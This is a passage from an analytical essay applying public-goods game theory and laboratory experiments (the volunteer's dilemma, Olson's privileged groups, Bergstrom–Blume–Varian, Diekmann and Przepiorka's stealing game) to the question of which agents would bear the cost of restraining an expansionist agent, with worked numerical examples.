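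In the nine-agent example, contributions stop the expansionist only if they total at least 12 units. An agent that expects the others to contribute an even share should do the same, but if it expects them to contribute nothing, it should contribute nothing too. Once the others have pledged more than 8 units, any remaining agent gains by supplying the rest. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a similar trap in a funding game for language-model agents and reports that some models fell into it while others never did.

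### The volunteer's dilemma among equals

Now suppose that one agent can stop the expansionist alone, and that doing so takes 3 units instead of 12. Each of the equal agents still has 4 units at stake. An agent that acts ends up 1 unit better off than if it submitted, and an agent that lets another act ends up 4 units better off. This example of step 4 of the argument is a volunteer's dilemma.

Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, set out what game theory predicts. It is an equilibrium for one agent to act while the rest do nothing, because none would gain by changing its choice alone. But there are as many of these equilibria as agents, and equals that cannot communicate have no way to choose among them. In the only equilibrium that treats them all alike, each acts with the same probability,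 p.

To find p, let U be what each agent saves if somebody acts, K the cost of acting and n the number of agents. An agent that acts gets U − K for certain. An agent that waits gets U unless all n − 1 others wait too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). The two choices are equally good when that probability equals K/U, which gives

p = 1 − (K/U)^(1/(n−1))

With U = 4 and K = 3, two agents each act with probability 25%, and the chance that at least one acts is 44%. The next table compares this with a case where K is much lower.

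| Number of agents | Each acts, K = 3 | Someone acts, K = 3 | Each acts, K = 0.4 | Someone acts, K = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 44% | 90% | 99% |
| 9 | 3.5% | 28% | 25% | 93% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 25% | 2.3% | 90% |

The chance that someone acts is lower in larger groups, even though more agents are available to help. However, it never falls below 1 − K/U, so reducing the burden of restraint helps far more than reducing the number of agents.

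In this equilibrium, the chance to free-ride adds nothing to each agent's expected gain. Waiting and acting are equally good, so each agent can expect to gain U − K, or 1 unit, the same as if it had acted itself. The nine together gain 9 units on average. If they could agree on one volunteer, they would gain 33.

Acting with a certain probability also requires the agents to choose independently. Nine copies of the same program, given the same information and no source of randomness, would all make the same choice. Either none would act, or all nine would and use 27 units on a job that takes 3.

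Giving agents the option to guard their own holdings can make things worse. If each of nine agents can use 2 units to protect its own holding, none will use 3 to protect everyone. Together they use 18 units when 3 would have been enough.

If stopping the expansionist takes 12 units and one agent must supply them all, the game becomes a missing hero dilemma. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) uses this name for cases where K is greater than U. Acting alone is then worse than submitting, and if one agent acts, a second gains nothing by joining in. Self-interested agents therefore never act, however many there are, although some participants in the paper's laboratory experiment did. Agents that can pool their resources face the threshold case instead, where they have a chance of stopping the expansionist.

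A fixed order of moves would settle the volunteer's dilemma. If the agents decide in turn and can see what the earlier ones did, everyone before the last can safely decline, because the last gains by acting when nobody else has. Varian finds the same advantage in moving first when two agents with similar interests contribute to a total. But a fixed order helps only if no agent can reconsider after the last one has decided.

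### Waiting for someone else to move

In a waiting game, each agent decides how long to hold out before doing the job itself. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) applies this idea to public goods that one volunteer can provide. Each player knows how heavy the burden of providing the good would be for itself, but not for the others. According to the summary in *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (Morath, 2011), the player with the lightest burden provides the good in equilibrium. That player has the least to gain by outlasting the others, so it gives in first. It still delays, because another player might have a lighter burden and be about to act.

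Morath adds a deadline, after which one of two players, picked at random, has to do the job. Shortly before the deadline, neither will volunteer, because each would rather take an even chance of avoiding it. If doing the job lowers a player's payoff by 3 units and each day of waiting lowers it by 0.1, neither will volunteer in the last 15 days.

Morath also finds that a player can gain by not learning its own cost of volunteering, if the other player can see whether it has found out. A player that learns its cost is low may do best to volunteer at once. Satisfied agents might likewise avoid investigating how easily they could stop an expansionist.

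When the agents are equals, waiting cannot reveal who is best placed to act, so the delay is pure loss. Suppose nine agents start with 10 units each and value every unit equally. An expansionist takes 0.1 units a day from each of them and will continue until it has everything, unless one of them spends 3 units to stop it. Lecture notes by the economist Jeremy Bulow give the condition for agents to keep waiting in equilibrium: the loss from waiting a little longer must equal the gain from outlasting the others multiplied by the chance that they give in during that time. Here an agent loses 0.1 units by waiting a day and saves 3 units if another agent acts first, so there must be about a one in thirty chance each day that one of the other eight acts.

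At that rate, the chance that somebody has acted reaches one half after about 18 days. After day 70, each agent has fewer than 3 units left to save, so acting alone would use more than it saves. There is a 7% chance that nobody has acted by then, in which case the nine lose everything. On average, each agent loses 3 units to thefts and the act of restraint combined. The group therefore loses 27 units, when restraint on the first day would have taken 3.

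Delay is more dangerous if the expansionist grows stronger from what it takes. If it starts with 10 units, and stopping it always uses up resources equal to 30% of its holdings, the amount needed starts at 3 units and rises by 0.27 a day. This gives each agent more reason to act early, and the chance that somebody has acted now reaches one half in about 6 days. But after about 19 days, stopping the expansionist requires more than any one agent has left, so the chance that nobody acts in time rises to 22%.

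A surplus makes it more likely that someone will act in time, provided the agents plan ahead. Suppose all nine are threshold agents with a satiation point of 8. At the start, acting takes 3 units, and an agent can draw 2 of them from its surplus. It would give up only 1 unit that it values, whereas it would eventually lose all 8 if nobody acted. The chance that nobody acts in time falls to about 10%. But if the agents respond only to losses that already affect their goals, they will do nothing for the first 20 days, while the expansionist uses up their surplus. By then, none of them has enough resources to stop it alone.

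## Does the largest stakeholder pay for everything?

Nine equal agents may all wait because nothing singles one out to act. According to the second half of step 5, unequal stakes settle who acts, and the agent with the most at stake bears the whole burden of restraint. Olson proposed this idea, and later economists found that it depends mainly on how the burden grows and on how contributing affects the contributor. The calculations below illustrate this with the unequal version of the nine-agent example, in which one agent has a stake of 20 units and the other eight have stakes of 2 each.

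### Olson's thesis

Olson called a group privileged if some member has reason to see the good provided "even if he has to bear the full burden of providing it himself". In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl (2008) restate this as the condition that at least one member gains more from another unit of the good than that unit costs. Such a group gets some of the good but usually too little, because the member providing it considers only its own gain.

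This leads to what Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small." The member with the most to gain provides a large amount of the shared good for its own benefit. The smaller members then already enjoy more of it than they would have provided on their own, so they contribute nothing. "Exploitation" is a strong word for this, since the small members do nothing to the large one, which is still better off than if nobody had contributed.

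Vilfredo Pareto had earlier applied the same reasoning to a party that gains at the expense of many others. If a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, that person will fight hard for it and the thousand will barely resist. An expansionist facing many equal victims is in that one person's position.

Olson concluded that the larger a group is, the less it furthers its common interests. Oliver later objected that larger groups also have more resources and more people who might contribute. For example, a student demonstration needs a minimum number of willing participants, and a big university is more likely to have them. Similarly, a large population of agents is more likely to include one with an unusually large stake. If that agent is the only one to contribute, its stake matters more than the average stake.

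### When every unit costs the same

Suppose G units of restraint are worth v × ln(1 + G) to an agent, where v is its stake and ln is the natural logarithm. Each additional unit is worth less than the one before. An agent gives up 1 unit of value for each unit of restraint it supplies, so it keeps adding units until the gain from one more, v/(1 + G), falls to 1, which happens when the total G reaches v − 1.

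The large holder therefore wants a total of 19 units, and each small holder wants a total of 1. Once the large holder has supplied 19, another unit is worth only 0.1 to each small holder, so the small holders supply nothing. The group would do best with 35 units, where the combined gain to all nine from one more unit, 36/(1 + G), falls to 1.

Step 5 is exactly right in this case. The large holder has 56% of the stakes and makes the entire contribution. Its net gain from contributing is about 40.9. If it gave nothing, the other eight would supply 1 unit between them, and its gain would fall to 13.9.

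The result does not depend on the tenfold gap in stakes. If one small holder's stake rose from 2 to 19, it would still contribute nothing, and it would gain 56.9, much more than the agent with a stake of 20. An agent can therefore do better by having slightly less at stake than another, or by appearing to. If all nine had stakes of 4, they would supply 3 units in total, but how much each would supply is undetermined.

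An expansionist may fight back, which turns restraint into a contest. Economists have studied contests between groups in which every member of the winning group enjoys the prize. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (*Top guns may not fire*, 2013) credit Kyung Hwan Baik with showing that when a group's effort is the sum of its members' efforts, only the member of each group who values the prize most makes any effort.

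A common way to model such a contest is to make each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. If each unit of effort costs the same for everyone, the satisfied agents' chance works out as

v / (v + u)

where v is the largest stake among them and u is what the expansionist has to gain. With u = 36, they have a 36% chance in the unequal version and a 10% chance in the equal version. If the nine could act as one, with all 36 units at stake, they would have a 50% chance. Pareto's thousand losers would have about one chance in a thousand, although together they have as much to lose as their opponent has to gain.

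Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, consider groups in which some members would lose if their own side won, like residents who would have to live beside a new airport. They allow such members to work against their own group. In one kind of equilibrium, only the member of each group with the most to gain acts. In the other, only the member with the most to lose acts, by sabotage, and the largest stakeholder pays nothing at all. A satisfied agent that depended on selling to the expansionist might become a saboteur of this kind. (The model has two divided groups, so it fits a lone expansionist only loosely.)

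### When each further unit costs more

*Selective incentives and intragroup heterogeneity in collective contests* notes that Baik's model assumes each additional unit of effort is equally burdensome. Much of the result depends on that assumption. But an agent usually gives first what it can most easily spare, so each further unit is more burdensome. This is especially clear for a threshold agent, which gives up nothing it values until its surplus runs out.

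Suppose instead that a total of G units of restraint benefits an agent by v × G, and that supplying g of those units itself sets the agent back by g²/2. Both amounts measure how well the agent's goals are served, not resources. After supplying g units, the agent would lose about g and gain v by supplying one more, so it stops at g = v whatever the others do. The large holder supplies 20 units and each small holder supplies 2, for a total of 36. Each agent contributes in proportion to its stake, so none free-rides completely.

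The costs are split much less evenly. The large holder bears a cost of 200 and each small holder a cost of 2, so the large holder bears about 93% of the total with 56% of the stakes. Its share is so high because its last few units of effort each cost far more than any unit the small holders supply. If cost rose with the cube of effort, its share would be about 80%. The share stays above 56% for any cost that rises as a power of effort, so a weaker form of Olson's claim holds.

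Unequal stakes are wasteful in this case. Nine agents with stakes of 4 would also supply 36 units, 4 from each, but at a total cost of 72 instead of 216.

The group as a whole would do best if every agent supplied 36 units, for a total of 324. But the small holders would have no reason to agree, because each would bear a cost of 648 for a benefit of 648, when it could have had a net gain of 70 by acting independently. The large holder would receive the entire net gain and would have to compensate the other eight out of it. Apparent exploitation of the great by the small can therefore also be a refusal by the small to contribute to something that mostly benefits the great.

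A surplus can make the problem disappear. Suppose again that every unit costs the same, and that each agent is a threshold agent whose satiation point is four-fifths of its holding, which is 40 for the large holder and 4 for each small one. The theft would leave the large holder 10 units short and each small one 1 unit short, so these are their stakes. Their surpluses are also 10 and 1. Each agent does best to give its whole surplus, because it has no other use for those units and each one adds to restraint. Together they supply 18 units. A nineteenth unit would have to come out of what some agent needs, and it would be worth slightly less than 1 to all nine combined. So they supply exactly the right amount, and no agent gives up anything it values. This ignores the value of keeping a surplus in case restraint fails.

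### When paying uses up an agent's own holdings

So far the agents' stakes have mattered more than their holdings. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) studied agents that divide what they have between their own use and a public good, each taking the others' contributions as given. They showed that under very weak assumptions there is exactly one equilibrium, so the agents don't have to choose among several, as they do in the volunteer's dilemma.

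For example, suppose every agent has utility

ln x + ln G

where x is what it keeps and G is the total supply of restraint. An agent contributes until one more unit is worth the same in either use, which happens when x = G. The agent with 50 units gives 25 and keeps 25. A small holder with 5 units would gain about 1/25 from adding a unit to restraint and lose about 1/5 by giving it up, so it gives nothing. In the equal version, each of the nine holds 10, gives 1 and keeps 9. Inequality raises the total from 9 units to 25, although in both cases it would take 45 to reach an outcome that could not be improved for everyone.

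The small holders are also better off under inequality. With this utility, an agent is better off whenever x × G is larger. That product is 81 for everyone in the equal version, but 5 × 25 = 125 for a small holder in the unequal version, despite owning half as much. In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) report a related general result: if all agents have the same preferences, maximising social welfare requires enough inequality that some of them are too poor to contribute.

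The large holder contributes here because it is rich. All nine agents care equally about restraint, since ln G enters everyone's utility in the same way, but giving up a unit hurts the large holder least. In the constant-cost case, it contributed because it had the most to lose. These agents are not satiable, because every doubling of what they keep adds the same amount to their utility. A rich satiable agent would have even less use for what it kept, so it would give more if it cared about restraint.

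The largest holder may contribute nothing, because it may not care about restraint. If the agent with 50 units did not care at all, the eight small holders would each give about 0.56 units, and total contributions would fall from 25 to 4.4.

### The wealth threshold and neutrality

When agents differ only in wealth, Faias and colleagues show that there is a threshold, w*, that separates contributors from the rest. An agent with wealth w gives

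max(0, w − w*)

so every contributor gives whatever it has above the threshold, and all contributors keep the same amount. With the logarithmic utility used here, w* equals the total supply. It is 25 in the unequal version, far above the small holders' 5 units, and 9 in the equal version, just below everyone's 10.

The economist Peter Warr first showed in 1983 that moving wealth from one contributor to another leaves the total contribution unchanged, as long as both remain contributors. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian later generalised this result. We can illustrate it by replacing the large holder with two agents that hold 50 units between them and keeping the eight that hold 5 each.

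| Holdings of the two agents | Richer agent gives | Poorer agent gives | Total supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 30 and 20 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 40 and 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 45 and 5 | 22.5 | 0 | 22.5 |

Moving 5 units between the two equal agents changes how much each contributes, but each still keeps 16.7 units and the total contribution stays the same. If enough wealth moves, the poorer agent falls below the threshold and stops contributing. After that, further concentration raises the total contribution.

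A small compulsory fund would therefore not raise the total if it collected only from agents that already contribute. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among the surprises of the 1986 paper that a fixed tax on people who already give, used to supply the same good, reduces their voluntary gifts by the full amount of the tax. If a fund took half a unit from each of the nine equals, each would voluntarily give half a unit less, and the total would still be 9.

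The threshold also explains why agents with smaller holdings stop contributing as the population grows. Five agents with 20 units each would supply 16.7 units between them, and an agent with 18 would add to that. Ten would supply 18.2, so the agent with 18 would give nothing. A hundred would supply 19.8, so even an agent with 19.5 would give nothing. The total never reaches 20, however many agents hold 20 units.

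Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, proved the general version, that the fraction of people who contribute falls towards zero as the economy grows. According to Faias and colleagues, only the richest still contribute in a large enough population. Andreoni took this as evidence against the model, because real charity looks nothing like it. He later wrote that the model was unlikely to describe giving to, for example, National Public Radio or the American Red Cross. Donors presumably have other motives, such as satisfaction in giving. Agents that care only about their own limited goals may lack those motives, in which case the model could fit them better than it fits people.

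If agents care about restraint to different degrees, wealth alone no longer determines who contributes. *Identifying the free riders* (Andreoni and McGuire, 1993) instead ranks agents by how much the others would have to supply before each one stopped contributing. Starting with the highest, it checks whether each agent and those ranked above it together have enough wealth to supply the amount at which that agent would stop. The first agent for which they do is a free-rider, and so is every agent ranked below it.

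Suppose an agent's utility is ln x + a × ln G, where a is the weight it puts on restraint. An agent with wealth w stops contributing once the others supply a × w. A small holder with 5 units and a weight of 1 stops once the others supply 5, while a large holder with 50 units and a weight of 0.05 stops once they supply 2.5. Eight small holders supply 4.4 without the large holder, so it gives nothing and benefits from the contributions of agents a tenth of its size. In this model, the agent most willing to contribute is the one with the highest a × w, which need not be the wealthiest agent or the one that puts the most weight on restraint.

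Andreoni and McGuire also show that adding agents cannot lower the total supply of restraint if agents spend part of any extra wealth on restraint and keep the rest. Large groups can supply far less restraint than would be best for their members, but they still supply at least as much as small ones.

### When one agent can do the whole job

In the volunteer's dilemma, the equal agents acted at random because none had a reason to act more often than another. In 1993, Andreas Diekmann extended the game to unequal players, where a stronger player is one that gains more from the good or loses less by providing it. He found that, oddly, the strongest player acts least often in the equilibrium where everyone acts at random.

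Suppose two agents have stakes of 20 and 2, and acting lowers an agent's payoff by 1. The larger stakeholder is indifferent between acting and waiting only if there is a 1 in 20 chance that the smaller one will wait. The smaller stakeholder is indifferent only if there is an even chance that the larger one will wait. So the smaller stakeholder acts 95% of the time and the larger one only 50%. The agent with less at stake acts more often because each agent's odds of acting depend on what would make the other indifferent.

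He, Wang and Li (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that this equilibrium does not last. They modelled populations in which a strategy spreads if it does better than average. Suppose the weak agent starts to wait slightly more than 5% of the time. The strong agent then gains by acting, so it acts more often, which gives the weak agent more reason to wait. Eventually the strong agent always acts and the weak one never does. A small change in the other direction can lead to the reverse.

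With one strong player and several weak ones, He and colleagues found that up to two outcomes are stable. In one, the strong player acts alone. In the other, it never acts, and each weak player acts with some probability, so sometimes nobody acts. When both are stable, the starting point determines which one occurs. The researchers relate this to social insects, in which queens police eggs in some species and workers in others.

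The weak players can be the ones who volunteer only if the strong player's stake is fairly close to theirs. If acting uses up 1 unit and the eight small holders are left to themselves, each would act about 9% of the time, and there would be a 45% chance that none did. An agent with 20 units at stake would not accept that risk to save 1 unit, so it would act. It would leave the job to the others only if its stake were below about 2.2 units.

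Evolutionary stability therefore gives limited support to step 5 in the unequal version. It describes where repeated play ends up, and a confrontation with an expansionist may happen only once. The model also makes all the weak players use the same strategy, which excludes another equilibrium, in which one small holder always acts and everyone else relies on it. That equilibrium disappears if one agent must bear the full cost of 12, since only the large holder then has a reason to act.

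### Where the prediction fails

The last result changes if agents can pool their contributions. Suppose restraint takes 12 units in total, as in the original example, and anything less achieves nothing. If each of the eight small holders gives 1.5 units, the large holder does not need to give anything. No small holder gains by withdrawing, because it would save 1.5 units and lose 2. Other divisions of the 12 units are also equilibria, including one in which the large holder contributes everything and one in which everyone contributes a third of its stake. A large holder that could convincingly refuse to contribute might get the others to contribute all 12 units.

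The largest stakeholder may also be unable to supply all the restraint it wants. In the case where every unit takes the same resources, it wants 19 units. If it can supply only 10, the small holders still add nothing, since they wanted a total of only 1. Others contribute only if they want a larger total than the largest stakeholder can supply. An agent with a stake of 15, for example, would want a total of 14 and would add 4. Without such an agent, the group gets 10 units instead of 19.

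A weakest-link task succeeds only if every agent does its part, no matter how much any one of them is willing to contribute. For example, if nine providers must all refuse to serve the expansionist, the largest stakeholder cannot refuse on behalf of the other eight.

The prediction is weaker still when two or more agents have similar stakes, especially if only the best single effort counts. Reuben and Riedl note that privileged groups should, in theory, largely overcome underprovision on such tasks. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, contrary to earlier predictions, the largest stakeholder may not act. In their model, at most one member of each group acts. There is always an equilibrium in which the largest stakeholder acts, but if another member's stake is close enough, there is also one in which that member acts and the largest stakeholder does nothing.

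If an expansionist has 36 units to gain, an agent with a stake of 20 could leave the fight to one with a stake of 15, but not to one with a stake of 2. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that strong members may join coalitions because they can sometimes leave the fighting to another member. If they always did the fighting, they would be no better off in a coalition than fighting alone.

The order in which agents decide can have a similar effect. In the constant-cost case, suppose the largest stakeholder moves first and commits to giving nothing. The next-largest then supplies one unit less than its own stake. If that stake is above about 7.7, the largest stakeholder does better by giving nothing than by supplying 19 units. The commitment has to be believable, because the next-largest would also give nothing if it expected the largest to make up the shortfall later.

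All of this assumes agents know who has the most at stake. Suppose an agent with a stake of 20 can stop the expansionist alone for 12 units, but suspects that another agent has even more to lose. It gains 8 units by acting, so it will wait if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to act. If two such agents each think the other is 50% likely to act, both will wait, and each will lose 20 units. The danger is greater among satiable agents because their stakes depend on satiation points that others cannot see.

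The neutrality result can also fail under uncertainty. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors' wealth is private information, redistribution can raise or lower total provision even if the same agents contribute. Compulsory provision may then displace voluntary gifts by less or more than the amount it supplies.

Satiability may be the most important exception, because a threshold agent's stake cannot exceed its satiation point. If all nine agents need 4 units, even the one that holds 50 has at most 4 at stake. If each unit of restraint takes the same amount of resources, they would supply at most 3 units in total, compared with 19 when one agent had a stake of 20. The large holder could still contribute more from its surplus, but only if it looked far enough ahead to see that it had a stake.

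## Laboratory experiments on who punishes

Diekmann and Przepiorka studied how people decide who acts in a volunteer's dilemma, a question that theory alone does not settle. In the "stealing game" they used, one player may take money from all the others, and any single victim can get it back for everyone.

### One round of the stealing game

In the 2015 version, four students form a group and each starts with 100 points, worth one Swiss franc. The computer randomly picks one of them as the potential thief.

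1. The potential thief decides whether to take 50 points from each of the other three.
2. After a theft, each victim decides separately whether to pay to reverse it.
3. If at least one victim pays, all four players get their original 100 points back, minus the cost for anyone who paid. A second payer adds nothing.
4. If no victim pays, the thief keeps the 150 stolen points.
5. Everyone learns what each group member did, and the computer forms new groups at random.

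The students played 30 rounds. In the last 15, a thief also lost 60 points whenever a victim paid. The researchers call paying "punishment" in both halves, although in the first half it only undid the theft.

If paying costs less than 50 points, the victims face a volunteer's dilemma. If it costs more, they face a missing hero dilemma.

### Equal and unequal victims

The 2015 experiment had 216 participants, all students in Zurich, and four versions of the game. In the equal groups, all three victims had the same cost, either 25 or 55 points. In the unequal groups, one "strong" victim had that cost and the other two had a cost 10 points higher. The second column of the table shows how often at least one victim would pay if all victims were self-interested. The figure in its second row also assumes that the victims settle on the strong one to pay.

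| Cost to each victim | Predicted punishment of thefts | Actual punishment | Exactly one victim paid | Stealing with the penalty in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 | 65% | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| 25, 35, 35 | 100% | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| 55, 55, 55 | 0% | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| 55, 65, 65 | 0% | 60% | 53% | 41% |

The unequal groups punished more thefts than the equal groups, even though the only change was that two of the three victims had higher costs. Coordination can explain the extra punishment, rather than lower costs. The strong victim, whose cost was unchanged, was much more likely to pay than the other two, and the unequal groups less often wasted money on a second payer.

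An earlier experiment by Przepiorka and Diekmann, reported in *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment* (2013), similarly found that differences in the cost of punishing let groups agree, without talking, that the strongest member would punish.

The students also punished when doing so left them worse off. In the equal groups, somebody spent 55 points to recover 50 after 44% of thefts. If the three victims decided independently, each punished about 18% of the time. Diekmann and Przepiorka attribute this to punitive preferences, a willingness to punish wrongdoers at one's own expense. Generosity could also explain it, because a victim who gave up 5 points returned 50 to each of the other two. Adding the penalty changed punishment rates little, so hurting the thief was probably not the main aim.

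Either way, the loss was tiny. A net loss of 5 points was worth 0.05 francs, and even a weak victim lost only 15 points. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect an agent to restrain the expansionist alone in the equal version of the nine-agent example, where it would lose 8 units on balance out of a holding of 10.

The last column of the table concerns deterrence. A thief gains 150 points if nobody pays for the penalty and loses 60 if somebody does, so stealing is profitable on average only if the chance of punishment is below about 71%. At the punishment rates in the table, a thief would lose an average of 20 points per theft in the unequal groups with low costs and 3 points in the equal ones. With high costs, a thief would gain an average of 24 points in the unequal groups and 58 in the equal ones.

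Stealing was rarest where punishment was most likely and most common where it was least likely, but the students did not act strictly on expected gains. In the groups where theft gained 58 points on average, 37% of potential thieves still left the others alone. Without the penalty, stealing remained very common in all four versions, since a thief who might have to return the money had nothing to lose by trying. An expansionist that only has to give back what it took also has nothing to lose.

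### Two victims or five

In the 2018 experiment by Przepiorka and Diekmann, 252 participants played in groups with either two or five victims. Acting was always worthwhile, because a victim could recover 50 points by giving up 25, or 35 if they were one of the weak players in an unequal group. The table gives results from the 15 rounds before the penalty came in.

| How often a victim paid | Two victims | Five victims |
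|---|---|---|
| Equal victims, predicted | 50% | 16% |
| Equal victims, actual | 47% | 24% |
| Strong victim in an unequal group, predicted | 100% | 100% |
| Strong victim, actual | 88% | 73% |
| Strong victim, last five of the 15 rounds | 90% | 84% |

Among equals, each victim was about half as likely to pay when there were five victims as when there were two. Thieves were still not noticeably safer in the larger groups. Theory predicted that the chance of punishment would fall from 75% to 58%, but victims in groups of five paid more often than predicted. If victims decided independently, the rates in the table imply that somebody paid about 72% of the time with two victims and 75% with five. The larger groups were less efficient, because two or more victims more often paid to reverse the same theft.

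In the unequal groups, the weak victims almost always left punishment to the strong one. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the second half of step 5, in which one agent bears the whole burden. The strong victim still let some thefts pass, especially in the larger groups and the early rounds. Przepiorka and Diekmann conjecture that players in groups of five took longer to notice that one of them could punish at a lower cost. They had not predicted this and leave it for further experiments to check. If they are right, groups need practice to coordinate, and agents that meet a dangerous expansionist may not get to practise on ten harmless thefts first.

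Przepiorka and Diekmann also cite similar behaviour outside their own laboratory. In one field experiment, people heard someone fall from a ladder. Trained nurses who had another person with them were as likely to help as people who were alone, but students were less likely to help when someone else was there. In groups of chimpanzees facing a volunteer's dilemma, the highest-ranking animal acted alone.

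### Low costs, large stakes and rotating roles

In these experiments the strong player had the lowest cost, whereas step 5 concerns the agent with the most at stake. In theory, a player with either advantage should be the one who volunteers. Diekmann and Przepiorka noted in 2015 that differences in benefit remained untested, and the 2018 experiment again varied only costs.

Stakes might work less well because satiable agents may be unable to see one another's stakes, and so might not know whom to rely on. In the experiment, by contrast, the instructions told every player that one victim had a lower cost.

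It is also unclear why the strong player acts. Its lower cost gives it more reason to punish but also makes it stand out, and Przepiorka and Diekmann leave open how much each matters. If standing out is enough, a group could settle on the wrong agent. For example, eight small holders might all wait for the one large holder to restrain an expansionist because it is obviously the strongest, even if it has no stake in doing so.

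The random roles may have made the burden of punishing easier to accept. A student who was the strong victim in one round could be a weak victim or the potential thief in the next, so nobody had to pay to punish every time. Theft also moved money between students without destroying any. Since everyone had the same chance of being the thief, if all the students had always stolen and never punished, they would have done equally well on average and wasted nothing.

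An expansionist does not swap roles with its victims, and the same satisfied agent might be the strongest every time. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a group can find a punisher without discussion, but they provide little evidence about whether that agent would keep punishing year after year.

Diekmann and Przepiorka are more optimistic and suggest that centralised enforcement could begin with reliance on the strongest member, before a group has an established authority or a common fund for punishment. In their experiment, even an arbitrary advantage was enough to start it.

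### When every contribution counts

In the stealing game, one payment is enough for the full punishment. Many other experiments use a linear public goods game, in which each player chooses how much to put into a common pot and every contribution benefits everyone. After seeing what the others gave, players can spend money to reduce one another's earnings. Punishments add up, as contributions do, so one player's punishment does not make another's useless.

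*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) used a game of this type in which some players' punishment did more damage than others'. With average punishing power held constant, unequal groups cooperated about as well as equal ones and were just as efficient. Inequality helped in the stealing game because the group needed exactly one volunteer, but there is less need to single out one player when contributions add up.

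In this experiment, the players with more power punished more than the rest. Nikiforakis and colleagues report that these players still earned more, while contributing similar amounts to the pot.

Reuben and Riedl tested unequal benefits directly by creating what Olson called privileged groups. Their 81 participants played in groups of three for ten rounds, keeping the same partners and receiving 20 tokens each per round. Ordinary members got back half a token for every token anyone contributed, so they lost by contributing. In each privileged group, one member got back one and a half tokens instead, so that member gained by contributing everything, whatever the others did. Where punishment was possible, a player could spend one token to take three from another.

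| | Ordinary groups | Privileged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average total contribution (out of 60), no punishment | 12.6 | 26.0 |
| Average total contribution (out of 60), with punishment | 47.2 | 37.1 |
| Rounds in which everyone gave everything, with punishment | 35.5% | 6.7% |

Without punishment, the privileged groups did better, as Olson's argument implies. But the high-benefit member gave about 17 tokens instead of 20, despite losing half a token for each one kept, whatever the others gave. This member also showed the "sucker effect", giving less after the others had given little.

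With punishment, the privileged groups lost their advantage. Their average contribution was lower than that of the ordinary groups, though the difference could be due to chance. Reuben and Riedl attribute this result to both the high-benefit and the low-benefit members. The high-benefit members' punishment depended little on how much each of the others had given, except that they punished less when everyone gave everything. Low-benefit members who had given nothing raised their contributions after being punished, but only about half as much as their counterparts in ordinary groups. They may have seen little wrong with giving less to a project that mostly benefited someone else.

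The high-benefit member did not do all the punishing either. On average it assigned 0.84 punishment points to each of the others per round, while each low-benefit member assigned 0.51, and this gap could also be due to chance. Taking the averages at face value, the member with 60% of the group's stake in the pot supplied about 45% of the punishment. In the stealing game, by contrast, the weak victims left almost all the punishment to the strong one.

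Punishment also raised the high-benefit member's average earnings from 42.0 to 52.4 tokens a round and lowered those of the low-benefit members from 28.5 to 24.2. Without punishment, the low-benefit members had earned more than people in ordinary groups because they could free-ride on the high-benefit member's contributions. Punishment removed this advantage.

### Disagreement over fair shares

Privileged groups may have trouble partly because their members disagree about how much each should contribute. Reuben and Riedl studied this in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, using 210 players in groups of three and a questionnaire for 225 non-players. In some groups, one member had twice as many points as the others. In other groups, everyone had the same number of points, but one member got back 0.75 points for each point contributed instead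 of 0.5. Unlike the privileged members in the earlier experiment, this member still lost points by contributing.

Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero in every kind of group. With punishment they stayed up, and about 40% of the groups reached full contributions in at least half of the rounds. The better-off member did not punish significantly more than the others in any kind of group.

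When group members held different amounts, they mostly agreed on what was fair. If the rich member could contribute everything, that member gave 28.3 points on average and the others gave 15.4, and both rich and poor punished as though contributions should be proportional to holdings. Rich and poor members each gave about 15 points when contributions were capped at 20, and both enforced equal contributions.

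When members benefited unequally, each side enforced the rule that suited it. The high-benefit member punished as though everyone should give the same amount, while the others punished as though the high-benefit member should give twice as much as they did. This pattern comes from groups that fell short of full contributions, and it weakens when all groups are included. Questionnaire respondents also agreed less about what was fair when benefits were unequal, with 31% thinking it fair for everyone to give everything, compared with 59% when members were equal.

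Satisfied agents with different stakes may find it harder to agree on how much each should contribute to restraining the expansionist than agents that differ only in their holdings, even if they can see one another's stakes. An agent with a small stake can argue that the largest stakeholder should contribute more because it gains more, and the largest stakeholder can answer that everyone wants the expansionist gone.

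### Which people punish

Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, found that people who won't contribute to a public good do pay to punish others, even though punishment is itself a contribution to the group. The researchers first asked students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About a quarter would give nothing in every case, and the researchers classed them as free-riders. About half were conditional cooperators, who would give more when others gave more.

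The students then played a single round with new partners. Without punishment, the free-riders gave 1.9 of their 20 tokens and the conditional cooperators 7.4. When punishment was possible, the free-riders gave nearly as much as the conditional cooperators. Among players who met someone who had given less than they had, 57% of the free-riders and 44% of the conditional cooperators paid to punish that person.

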